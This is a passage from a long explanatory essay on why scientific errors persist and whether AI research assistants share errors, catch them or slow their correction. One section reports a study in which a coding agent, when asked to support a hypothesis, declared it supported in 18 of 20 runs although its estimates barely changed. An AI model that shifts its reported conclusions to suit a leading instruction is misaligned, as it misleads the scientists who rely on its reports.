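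Two readers independently judged whether papers citing the 1993 studies favoured vitamin E. They read every third citing paper from 1997, every second one from 2001 and all of them from 2005. Multiplying the 1997 results by three and the 2001 results by two gives a rough count for each of those years.

| Year | Share of citing papers that favoured vitamin E | Estimated number of favourable papers |
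|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 123 |
| 2001 | 57% | 64 |
| 2005 | 50% | 28 |

Five years after HOPE, half of the citing papers still favoured vitamin E. But the number of such papers had fallen by more than three quarters, so the share alone overstates how much support remained. Some of the fall was the usual decline in citations as papers age. In 2006 the vitamin E studies drew 20% as many citations as in 1997, while other papers from the same journal and year drew 55%.

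The method also tends to overrepresent supporters of vitamin E, because researchers who have given up on it have little reason to cite the studies that recommended it. Tatsioni and colleagues checked this by sampling 29 papers from 2005 that cited HOPE. Six of them (21%) still favoured vitamin E and 12 (41%) were against it.

Beta-carotene, a supplement that researchers once hoped would prevent cancer, is a clearer case of neglect. Trials in 1994–1996 contradicted the claim that it did. In 2006, ten of 16 papers citing the best-known review in its favour still supported the claim, and none of the ten mentioned the main trial against it. The sample was small, but all 16 papers appeared in specialist journals. For vitamin E, the odds that a paper favoured the supplement were about 12 times higher in specialist journals than in general medical ones. Specialists who study how antioxidants work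 may have the most reason to keep defending the claim.

Even a formal retraction may not stop researchers from citing a paper. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, describes a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that its journal retracted in 2008 for falsified data. According to research he cites, more than 100 publications cited the trial favourably over the next 11 years, and almost none mentioned the retraction.

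### Authority, money, training and slow outcomes

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used software to group papers on similar topics, identified 3,076 small subfields in which those scientists had worked, and compared each with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

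After a star scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, these new papers had made up for the loss. The increase was largest, at about 38%, among papers in the top 1% by citations, and it came mostly from papers that did not build on the subfield's earlier literature.

Few of the stars could have blocked anyone. Fewer than 1% sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and few had written editorials for journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure, although there were also fewer newcomers where the star's close collaborators controlled grants or journals.

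The study counts papers and does not record whether any of the stars were wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about errors, and the 8.6% rise is modest. In 11 of the 14 rows of the table, correction took less than 20 years, about half a career, so many of the people who changed their minds must have held the old belief themselves. Pauling kept some American crystallographers away from quasicrystals, but researchers in the rest of the world still studied them. Authority may do more damage by spreading an error, as Spock's did, than by defending one.

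Training also slowed correction, most clearly among American geologists, who had learned one model of the Earth's crust, and among nurses who had learned to put babies to sleep on their fronts. But it usually slowed the spread of a correction after the evidence was in, which was the shorter part of the delay.

Funding affected when the test happened. Among the trials in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of reversals, 64% had only non-industry funding and 9% had only industry funding, although industry paid for 35 to 49% of registered trials between 2006 and 2014. A company has little to gain from testing a product that already sells. A public institute paid for CAST, and a navy paid for many of the sea-floor surveys for other purposes.

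Trials cost more when the outcome takes longer to appear, which helps explain why one trial settled the advice on peanuts and none has settled the advice on saturated fat. Correction was also slow in psychology, where a joint experiment was cheap but journals and universities gave little credit for repeating old work.

Fourteen cases are too few to separate these causes precisely. The best single explanation is that correction waited until someone had both the money and a reason to run the decisive test. Authority and training seem to have mattered less, except in geology.

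### The errors that are missing from the list

A list of corrected errors leaves out those that nobody has corrected yet. A historian who made such a list in 1950 would have omitted fixed continents, the acid theory of ulcers and the belief that all crystals have repeating structures, because most specialists still accepted them.

Suppose a science adopts three false beliefs every year for 60 years. Of each year's three, one takes 10 years to correct, one takes 30 and one takes 90. At the end, a historian counts the corrections.

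| Time to correction | Errors adopted | Corrected so far | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 years | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 years | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All | 180 | 80 | 100 |

The historian sees 80 corrected errors that lasted an average of

(50 × 10 + 30 × 30) / 80 = 17.5 years

but the true average for all 180 is 43 years. The slowest errors have left no trace in the record, however carefully the historian dates the others.

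The historian could fix this with a list of the 100 uncorrected errors and their ages. Those errors have lasted about 2,300 years in total, and the corrected ones lasted 1,400. Dividing the combined 3,700 years by the 80 corrections gives 46 years, which is close to the truth. But nobody can make that list, because an uncorrected error looks like a fact. The official advice on saturated fat may be an example. If it is a mistake, it has lasted 65 years, since 1961. That is longer than any error in the main table lasted before it was corrected, counting from the first good evidence.

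Some errors go uncorrected even though somebody knows about them. For *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to describe published findings of their own that they no longer believed because of their own mistakes. The project's website drew about 4,700 views but received only 13 statements. An accompanying survey suggested that such doubts are common among researchers and rarely become public.

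Relying on famous cases, by contrast, probably makes the estimate too high for corrected errors, because an error that a field fixes within a year seldom gets a history. The ten-year median therefore describes these cases reasonably well but is a poor estimate for errors in general. Counting the forgotten quick corrections could bring the figure only a little below ten years, but counting the missing errors could raise it far higher.

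### Hormone therapy after 2002

A correction can also go too far. In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with another hormone, progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Besides relieving menopause symptoms, the hormones were supposed to prevent heart disease and dementia. The Women's Health Initiative, which also ran the large low-fat trial, tested this by randomly assigning more than 26,000 women to hormone pills or a placebo.

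The first results came out in 2002 and linked the pills to more strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages. In 2003 the FDA began putting its most serious warning, a boxed warning, on oestrogen products.

This was one of the fastest changes in practice on record, but the women in the trial were 63 on average, about ten years older than most women who want relief from hot flushes. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues reanalysed the trial data by time since menopause. Heart disease was 24% less common on hormones among women who had started within ten years of menopause (margin of error from 50% less to 16% more), and 28% more common among those who had started 20 or more years after it (3% to 58% more). The pattern suggested that hormones might be safer for the heart in younger women, but the trend fell just short of the team's strict threshold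 for statistical significance.

On 10 November 2025 the US health department announced that the FDA would start removing the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. The warning about cancer of the womb lining stays on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. In July 2025 a panel convened by the FDA's commissioner had dismissed the 2002 study and recommended the change, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. The FDA has since approved new labels for six products, and 29 companies have submitted label changes.

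Supporters have a good argument about younger women. The FDA says only about 2 million of the roughly 41 million women aged 46 to 65 received a hormone prescription in 2020. JoAnn Manson, who helped run the original trial, told OPB that the warning frightened everyone away, and that without it doctors might pay more attention to differences by age.

Some health organisations urged caution, according to Consultant360's *HHS, FDA Initiate Removal of Black Box Warning on Hormone Therapy Products*. They had reason to, because HHS went well beyond calling the warning too broad. It said that women who start hormones early may cut their risk of heart disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%, without naming the studies behind those figures. Similar figures have misled doctors before. An observational study in 1996 found 60% less Alzheimer's disease among women on oestrogen. The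 randomised trial that followed in 2004 pointed towards more dementia among women on hormones, although its margin of error was wide and its participants older. Women who choose hormones may be healthier to begin with, as the families who followed the advice on front sleeping seem to have been.

The trial's main conclusion still holds. In 2013 Manson and colleagues reviewed its full results and advised against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. Applying the same warning to women of 50 who wanted hormones for a few years to relieve symptoms was probably an overcorrection, and the FDA took 22 years to begin undoing it. If doctors now start prescribing hormones to protect the heart and brain, they will be returning to the belief the trial was designed to test.

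## Whether AI research assistants share the same errors

Several of the historical corrections came from people outside the group that shared the error. Radar engineers showed that the accepted value for the speed of light was wrong, and South African geologists collected evidence for continental drift while most American geologists dismissed the idea. If a scientist consults several AI research assistants, one of them can correct the others in this way only if the assistants make different mistakes.

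### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

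Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance matches are rarer. The usual correction for chance is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
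| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 0.40 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 0.34 |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

More accurate models had more similar errors. In the team's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two that are each one standard deviation better than average do so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company adds only two points. The pattern is weaker on Hugging Face, where above-average accuracy adds about five points, while sharing a company and a base architecture adds 14. Kim and colleagues report that another team found that more capable models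 make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also accounts for the models' confidence.

Part of the trend may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error. Good models also mainly miss hard questions, some of which may have one especially plausible wrong option. Still, scientists will mostly use the most accurate models, and these results suggest that buying them from different companies protects against shared errors less than it seems to.

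### Why 0.40 is not the r of the formula

0.40 is not a valid value of r in the formula for the effective number of independent opinions, because r describes how errors correlate across all questions. Kim's measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong and does not show how many of those there are. Using 0.40 as r would imply that a panel of models, however large, is equivalent to at most 1/0.40, or 2.5, independent ones.

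Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions they get wrong could be unrelated or exactly the same.

| | Unrelated questions | The same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 2.4% | 12% |
| Both give the same answer, right or wrong | 66.4% | 92% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 3.6% | 13% |

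Kim's measure is 60% in both columns. If a scientist trusts only answers that both models give, the error rate falls from 20% to under 4% in the first column, but only to 13% in the second.

Kim's team also collected data that come closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the team subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's error. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, which would limit any panel to about 1.5 independent opinions. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the team subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores, so any mistake by the human looks like a mistake the models share. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

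Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, marking other models' answers by whether they matched its own. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer that both gave counted as right. It understated the accuracy of models better than the judge. Reviewers who share a field's standard method are likewise prone to missing the errors it produces.

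### Scientific questions

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, wrote 1,125 questions based on tasks from real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They compared four leading models of 2025 from different companies: GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, the results of every pair of models had a correlation above 0.8.

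Song's team correlated the models' scores on different kinds of task, though *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as "pairwise error correlations". GPT-5, for example, scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum. Another model that does well on the first task and badly on the second will have scores highly correlated with GPT-5's, even if the two models' errors within each task are unrelated. The 0.8 therefore shows that the models have similar strengths and weaknesses, and it can't serve as r either.

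Castellacci and colleagues also write that Song's team attributed the convergence to shared training data. Song's team was more cautious, writing that the shared weaknesses "plausibly" come from similar training data and objectives. A reader who saw the figure only in the later paper would think the evidence is stronger than it is.

Song and colleagues found some direct evidence of shared errors. All four models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. If each model had independently missed 30% of the questions, all four would have missed any given question less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. A better one is that some questions are hard for everyone. Song's team also chose this example to illustrate shared errors. Whatever the reason for the errors, a scientist taking a vote among the models would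 have gotten a unanimous wrong answer on those four questions.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique, shows how an error in the published record can reach several models. The phrase seems to have arisen when software digitised two-column bacteriology articles from the 1950s and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

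Decades later, the phrase appeared in scientific papers, some from Iran. A mistranslation may explain its use in the Iranian papers, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By early 2025, about 20 papers had used the phrase.

Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology then gave language models passages from the old articles to continue. GPT-3 and later models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced the phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The team thought the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many AI companies use for training.

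Asking a model to continue an old passage tests its memory, and doesn't show that an assistant would recommend the technique to a scientist. Some of the papers may also have taken the phrase from the mistranslation rather than from a model. The phrase was easy to trace only because it is nonsense that hardly anyone would write independently. A false but plausible claim could spread the same way without anyone knowing where each model got it.

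### Outdated medical advice

Old medical conclusions can also survive in training data after newer evidence has overturned them. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) describes MedChangeQA, a test built from Cochrane reviews, with 512 questions on which an updated review reached a different verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little.

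Eight models answered each question from memory with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. They gave the outdated verdict 32.0% to 40.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, by at most 4.8 points on a 100-point score. Llama 3.3 matched the new verdicts better, by 7.4 points.

The team's other evidence is more persuasive. On the full set of 16,501 Cochrane questions, the models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 and found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of recent ones. Older reviews have had more time to spread across the web, so every model trained on web text is likely to have the same imbalance.

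Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, showed seven models current advice on HIV and diabetes, along with "outdated" versions that the researchers had written themselves. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90% of cases but rejected the outdated advice in only 39.5%. Since the models could not have learned the invented versions as old guidelines, the result suggests that they tend to agree with whatever advice they are shown. That would itself be a shared bias, though the much smaller Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the outdated advice.

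Research assistants can search for new evidence, so it matters what they do with it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduced ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the earlier recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded the answers.

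| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied the change in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (best) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (small, studied in most detail) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (weakest) | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5 had also helped to build the benchmark, which could have biased the grades. But two doctors who checked 300 of the answers found an even wider gap between recognising changes and applying them in full. They judged 144 answers incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong.

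Few of these failures came from repeating old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated guidance in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% were incomplete. More often, the answers left out a condition or got the strength of a recommendation wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence cut the outdated answers to 4.3% but barely changed the share that applied the change in full. Zeng and colleagues compared how often the models failed, not whether they failed on the same changes, so their results don't measure shared error. The test also gave the models the right document, which an assistant at work would have to find for itself.

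### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date could in principle show whether AI can depart from the consensus of its training data. If a model trained on astronomy from before Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have done more than repeat its sources.

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a model with 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model first learned English from 2,851 old and more recent books, with passages on modern astronomy filtered out, and then trained on ancient and medieval astronomy. About 4 to 8% of its continuations, depending on the definition and the stage of training, mentioned a moving Earth or hinted at a Sun-centred system. In one, the Earth "moves on its axis" in the middle of a muddled passage about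 Saturn and Leo. Another AI model rated about 94% of the continuations only partly coherent.

A moving Earth appeared in 8.3% of the model's answers before it was trained on old astronomy and in 5.7% afterwards, so the idea may have come from traces of modern knowledge in the general books. It may also have been available in the astronomy collection, which included works by Aristotle and Ptolemy, who discussed a moving Earth in order to reject it.

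GPT-1900 is about 30 times larger, with 3.29 billion parameters, and was trained on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Its developer then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One early version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test, and a later version scored higher. But someone who knew modern physics had chosen the observations, and working out which ones mattered was much of the difficulty for physicists at the time. According to the description of another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model had also seen some text from after 1900.

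Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers want to find out whether such models can come up with inventions made after their training data ends. But they used recent Claude models to help turn Talkie into a chatbot, and they describe accidental contamination with later knowledge as a major challenge (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute, because such prompts do not reliably keep out later knowledge (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

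The historical models are too small for these experiments to settle much. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in the MedChangeQA test, has 685 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Talkie and 6,000 times as many as the pre-Copernican model. A small model that doesn't depart from the consensus of its period may be too weak to reason about the subject, and one that does may have picked up the answer from a stray modern passage. Larger historical models would need more old text, and there may not be enough. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the roughly three trillion that went into the data for OLMo 2.

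Continental drift might be a fairer test than relativity. A model with a 1930 cutoff could be trained on both Wegener and his critics, so it would not have to invent the theory. Researchers could check whether it gives the evidence more weight than most geologists of the time did.

### Coding agents that vary their methods

The best evidence against the worry about shared errors comes from AI agents that write and run their own analyses. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT 5.5) each analyze 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already studied this question with the same data.

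The agents did not settle on one standard analysis. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' statistical models was identical to any of the human teams' models. But the results were similar, and in all three groups most estimates were too close to zero to be statistically significant. If the agents had shared a strong bias that human researchers lack, their estimates should have differed more from the human teams'.

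The agents still resembled each other more than the human teams resembled one another. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 possible choices in each analysis, such as which countries to include, and measured similarity as

similarity = choices that both analyses made / choices that at least one of them made

The median similarity in analysis choices was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex and about 0.45 between human analyses. If each analysis makes 20 choices, two analyses would share about 14 at the first level and 12 or 13 at the second. Separate runs of Codex were even more similar, at 0.70. Both agents also used a narrower range of countries than the human teams, and both differed from those teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale. These patterns suggest a shared habit. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration in these data, so agreement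 with the human teams does not prove that either group is right.

The agents' stated conclusions were much easier to influence. Alizadeh's team repeated the task with an instruction to look for defensible analyses that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of its runs that called the hypothesis supported rose from two in 20 to 18. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five. Scientists who all give Claude Code the same leading instruction could therefore reach the same poorly supported conclusion, each with a varied set of analyses that seems to support it.

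## Whether AI research assistants speed or slow correction

AI assistants might produce shared mistakes, but they can also help correct mistakes. They already find many that a careful reader could find in a paper, its data or its code. There is much less evidence that they can find mistakes a whole field shares. There are also signs that negative results, which help expose such mistakes, have become rarer since ChatGPT's release.

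### Planted errors in clinical trials

In a study published in 2008, researchers added nine major errors and five minor ones, such as a faulty procedure for randomising patients, to each of three published trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the 607 reviewers who took part found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors.

Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 language models. They posted the results in October 2026 as a preprint, which journal reviewers have not yet checked. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers, according to the Polish technology site Geekweek. The weakest model found more than half. Average review time ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across the models.

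The models might have been trained on text about the 2008 study. Rust's team therefore planted the same types of error in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score was 99%, so memorization probably does not explain the result.

The comparison still gives the models an advantage. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. The models could also draw on reporting standards that were not yet universal in 2008. Gomenyuk (2026), writing in the Russian science magazine N + 1, reports that two other AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key. Anthropic made both of them as well as the winner, but the answer key should have limited any bias.

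False alarms are a bigger problem. The models reported faults in 14 to 29% of papers without planted errors. If 50 of every 1,000 trials contained a certain error, a model that caught 96% of those but also flagged 14% of the sound trials would flag 48 flawed trials and 133 sound ones. Almost three in four warnings would be wrong. The real share may be lower, because some of the apparent false alarms could be genuine faults. The fault the models reported most often in unaltered papers, including some from leading journals, was that the conclusions went beyond the results.

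Models have done much worse on other tests. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI to insert 713 errors into machine-learning papers, each of which undermined a key claim. The best model, GPT-5, located the faulty passage within ten guesses 39.1% of the time. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about 21%.

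Those tests used older models, and progress has been fast. But as late as November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concluded that models could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in reports of trials. Trial reports are also unusually easy to check, because they follow a strict format and the same omissions recur.

### Errors in published papers and reference books

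James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues used GPT-5 to check papers from leading AI conferences for mistakes with a verifiable answer, such as wrong formulas and calculations. At NeurIPS, one of those conferences, the average number of mistakes GPT-5 reported per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). If that rate holds for all the papers, the 2025 average is about 4.9 real mistakes. Most of the mistakes were minor. The experts' check does not show how many mistakes GPT-5 missed.

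Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes how AI has also exposed old errors in reference works. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, which chemists use to identify substances and plan distillation (Inc. Russia). The predictions kept disagreeing with a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong until he read the original papers and found the errors were in the database. The model also led him to inaccurate measurements, about a century old, that modern reference works had copied.

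These were shared errors, since every chemist who looked up one of these values got the same wrong number. But only some of the values were wrong, so they stood out against the rest. A model trained on data that were all wrong in the same direction, like Birge's measurements of the speed of light, would have learned the bias.

### Reproduction with and without AI

The best experiment on how people work with these tools used models from 2024. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose two further checks on the findings. Human-only teams worked without AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely, and AI-led teams had to work through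 ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major coding errors found, on average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found, on average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37% is out of date, because coding agents have improved a lot since 2024. It is more worrying that the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, even though they had the same resources plus ChatGPT. Brodeur's team could not establish why, but one possible reason is that people relied too much on the assistant. If so, better models would not necessarily solve the problem, since people may check a better assistant even less.

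In 2026 researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents test 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, another AI conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34, and more than 80% in only eight. These failures do not show that the papers were wrong, because the agents may have made errors. In the social science experiment, the organisers had reproduced every selected result beforehand, so all the failures were the teams' own. Nobody has reported a similar check on the ICML papers.

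### AI as a peer reviewer

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer raised.

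The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, often because they did not know a subfield's usual methods. Criticisms from two AI reviewers also overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. Some of this overlap is harmless, because good reviewers should notice the same serious faults. But the overlap means that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that models make correlated errors.

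Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University also found that AI reviews were better than human ones. They used Claude Opus to write a counterpart to each of 134 human reviews. Former journal editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The test was small, with three editors judging only ten pairs. If each editor ranked all ten, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could make science more uniform.

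In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave describes critics' fear that journals' instructions to AI reviewers will make today's dominant views permanent. The history of continental drift gives this fear some support. *Nature* rejected Morley's explanation of the magnetic stripes but soon published a similar one by Vine and Matthews. A journal that sent every paper to one model with one set of instructions might have rejected both.

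### Disputed choices that look like errors

In 2026 an author on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers, points out in the post *In defense of astrophysics* that the audit screened about 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text, and found little. All 872 errors came from 659 papers that the audit examined more closely.

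Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the claims. The first concerned a 2015 paper that said its galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought this was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so he did not consider it an error. The audit's proposed correction relied heavily on a way of calibrating the observations that astronomers generally avoid using alone. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the 2015 paper, because he has criticised it in another paper.

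The examples show why the same model could do so well on the clinical trials, where each planted error had an agreed answer, but they are too few to show how many of the 872 claims are wrong. Which calibration to trust is a matter of judgement, and specialists can reasonably disagree. If an audit counts every such choice as an error, researchers have to spend time defending their choices instead of fixing real mistakes, and the public may come to think a field is much less reliable than it is. Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect a full audit to uncover some fraud and far more ordinary errors.

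### Fewer null results and fewer topics

A null hypothesis is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. False beliefs are often corrected by studies that support a null hypothesis, as happened with the joint replications of ego depletion. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 language models the background and central question of recent preprints and had them propose hypotheses. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses in their own papers, and every model, including those that could search the web, did so even less often.

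Bao's team think the models learned this habit from a literature with few null results. If so, the models could extend publication bias, because scientists who took their ideas from a model would be less likely to run such studies at all.

The team then examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no null claim. The share without one had been falling, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bao and colleagues say this rise undid a decade of progress.

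They attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, and the rise was larger in medicine, where researchers use AI more. But many other things changed in the same years, and most scientists do not report whether they used a chatbot. The count also covers only abstracts. A model that tidies up an abstract might drop a null result that readers would still find in the full paper.

Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who use AI publish more papers, while research as a whole covers fewer topics. This could delay the correction of errors in the neglected topics, much as ulcer research stalled while specialists studied little except acid.

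Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could slow science because progress is limited by the time scientists have to read and understand new work, and extra papers use up that time. They also worry that a tool that predicts well can keep a flawed theory in use. Both points are arguments rather than measurements, but the ulcer case fits the second, since acid-reducing drugs worked well enough that few doctors looked for another cause.

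Fabricated references add to the work of checking. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found the rate of fabricated references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Many were in review articles, which guideline panels rely on. Software can find fabricated references by looking up each one.

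### What the simulations assume

Bao's team also simulated a field with different amounts of AI use. In their model, more AI use leads to more studies, but also to a larger shared bias and fewer published null results. A simplified version shows the tradeoff between more studies and more shared bias. Suppose each study's private error has a variance of 1, and AI triples the number of studies from n to 3n but adds a shared bias with a variance of 0.02. The variance of the average then changes from 1/n to 1/(3n) + 0.02.

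| Studies without AI | Variance without AI | Variance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| 33 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

The extra output helps a new field with few studies but moves a field with many studies further from the truth. Bao's simulation gave the same pattern. Suppressing null results lowered the model's score for net knowledge from 0.76 to 0.47. Bao and colleagues call the simulation an existence proof, meaning that it shows such harm is possible. They built the harmful effects into the model, so it is not evidence of how large those effects are in real science.

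Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, asked whether AI advice leads scientists to settle too early on similar methods. In their model, a research strategy is a list of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. Suppose there are two decisions, and a team scores 0.6 for answering no to both, 0.4 for answering yes to only one, and 1 for answering yes to both. A team that starts with no to both, changes one decision at a time and keeps only changes that raise its score will never reach the best strategy, because either first change lowers its score to 0.4.

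Teams in the model can change decisions within their expertise, copy a more successful colleague or ask an AI tool, which advises on only some of the decisions. When the tool gave every team the same advice, it helped only if teams used it moderately and the decisions it advised on were largely separate from the rest. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only under the same conditions. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions.

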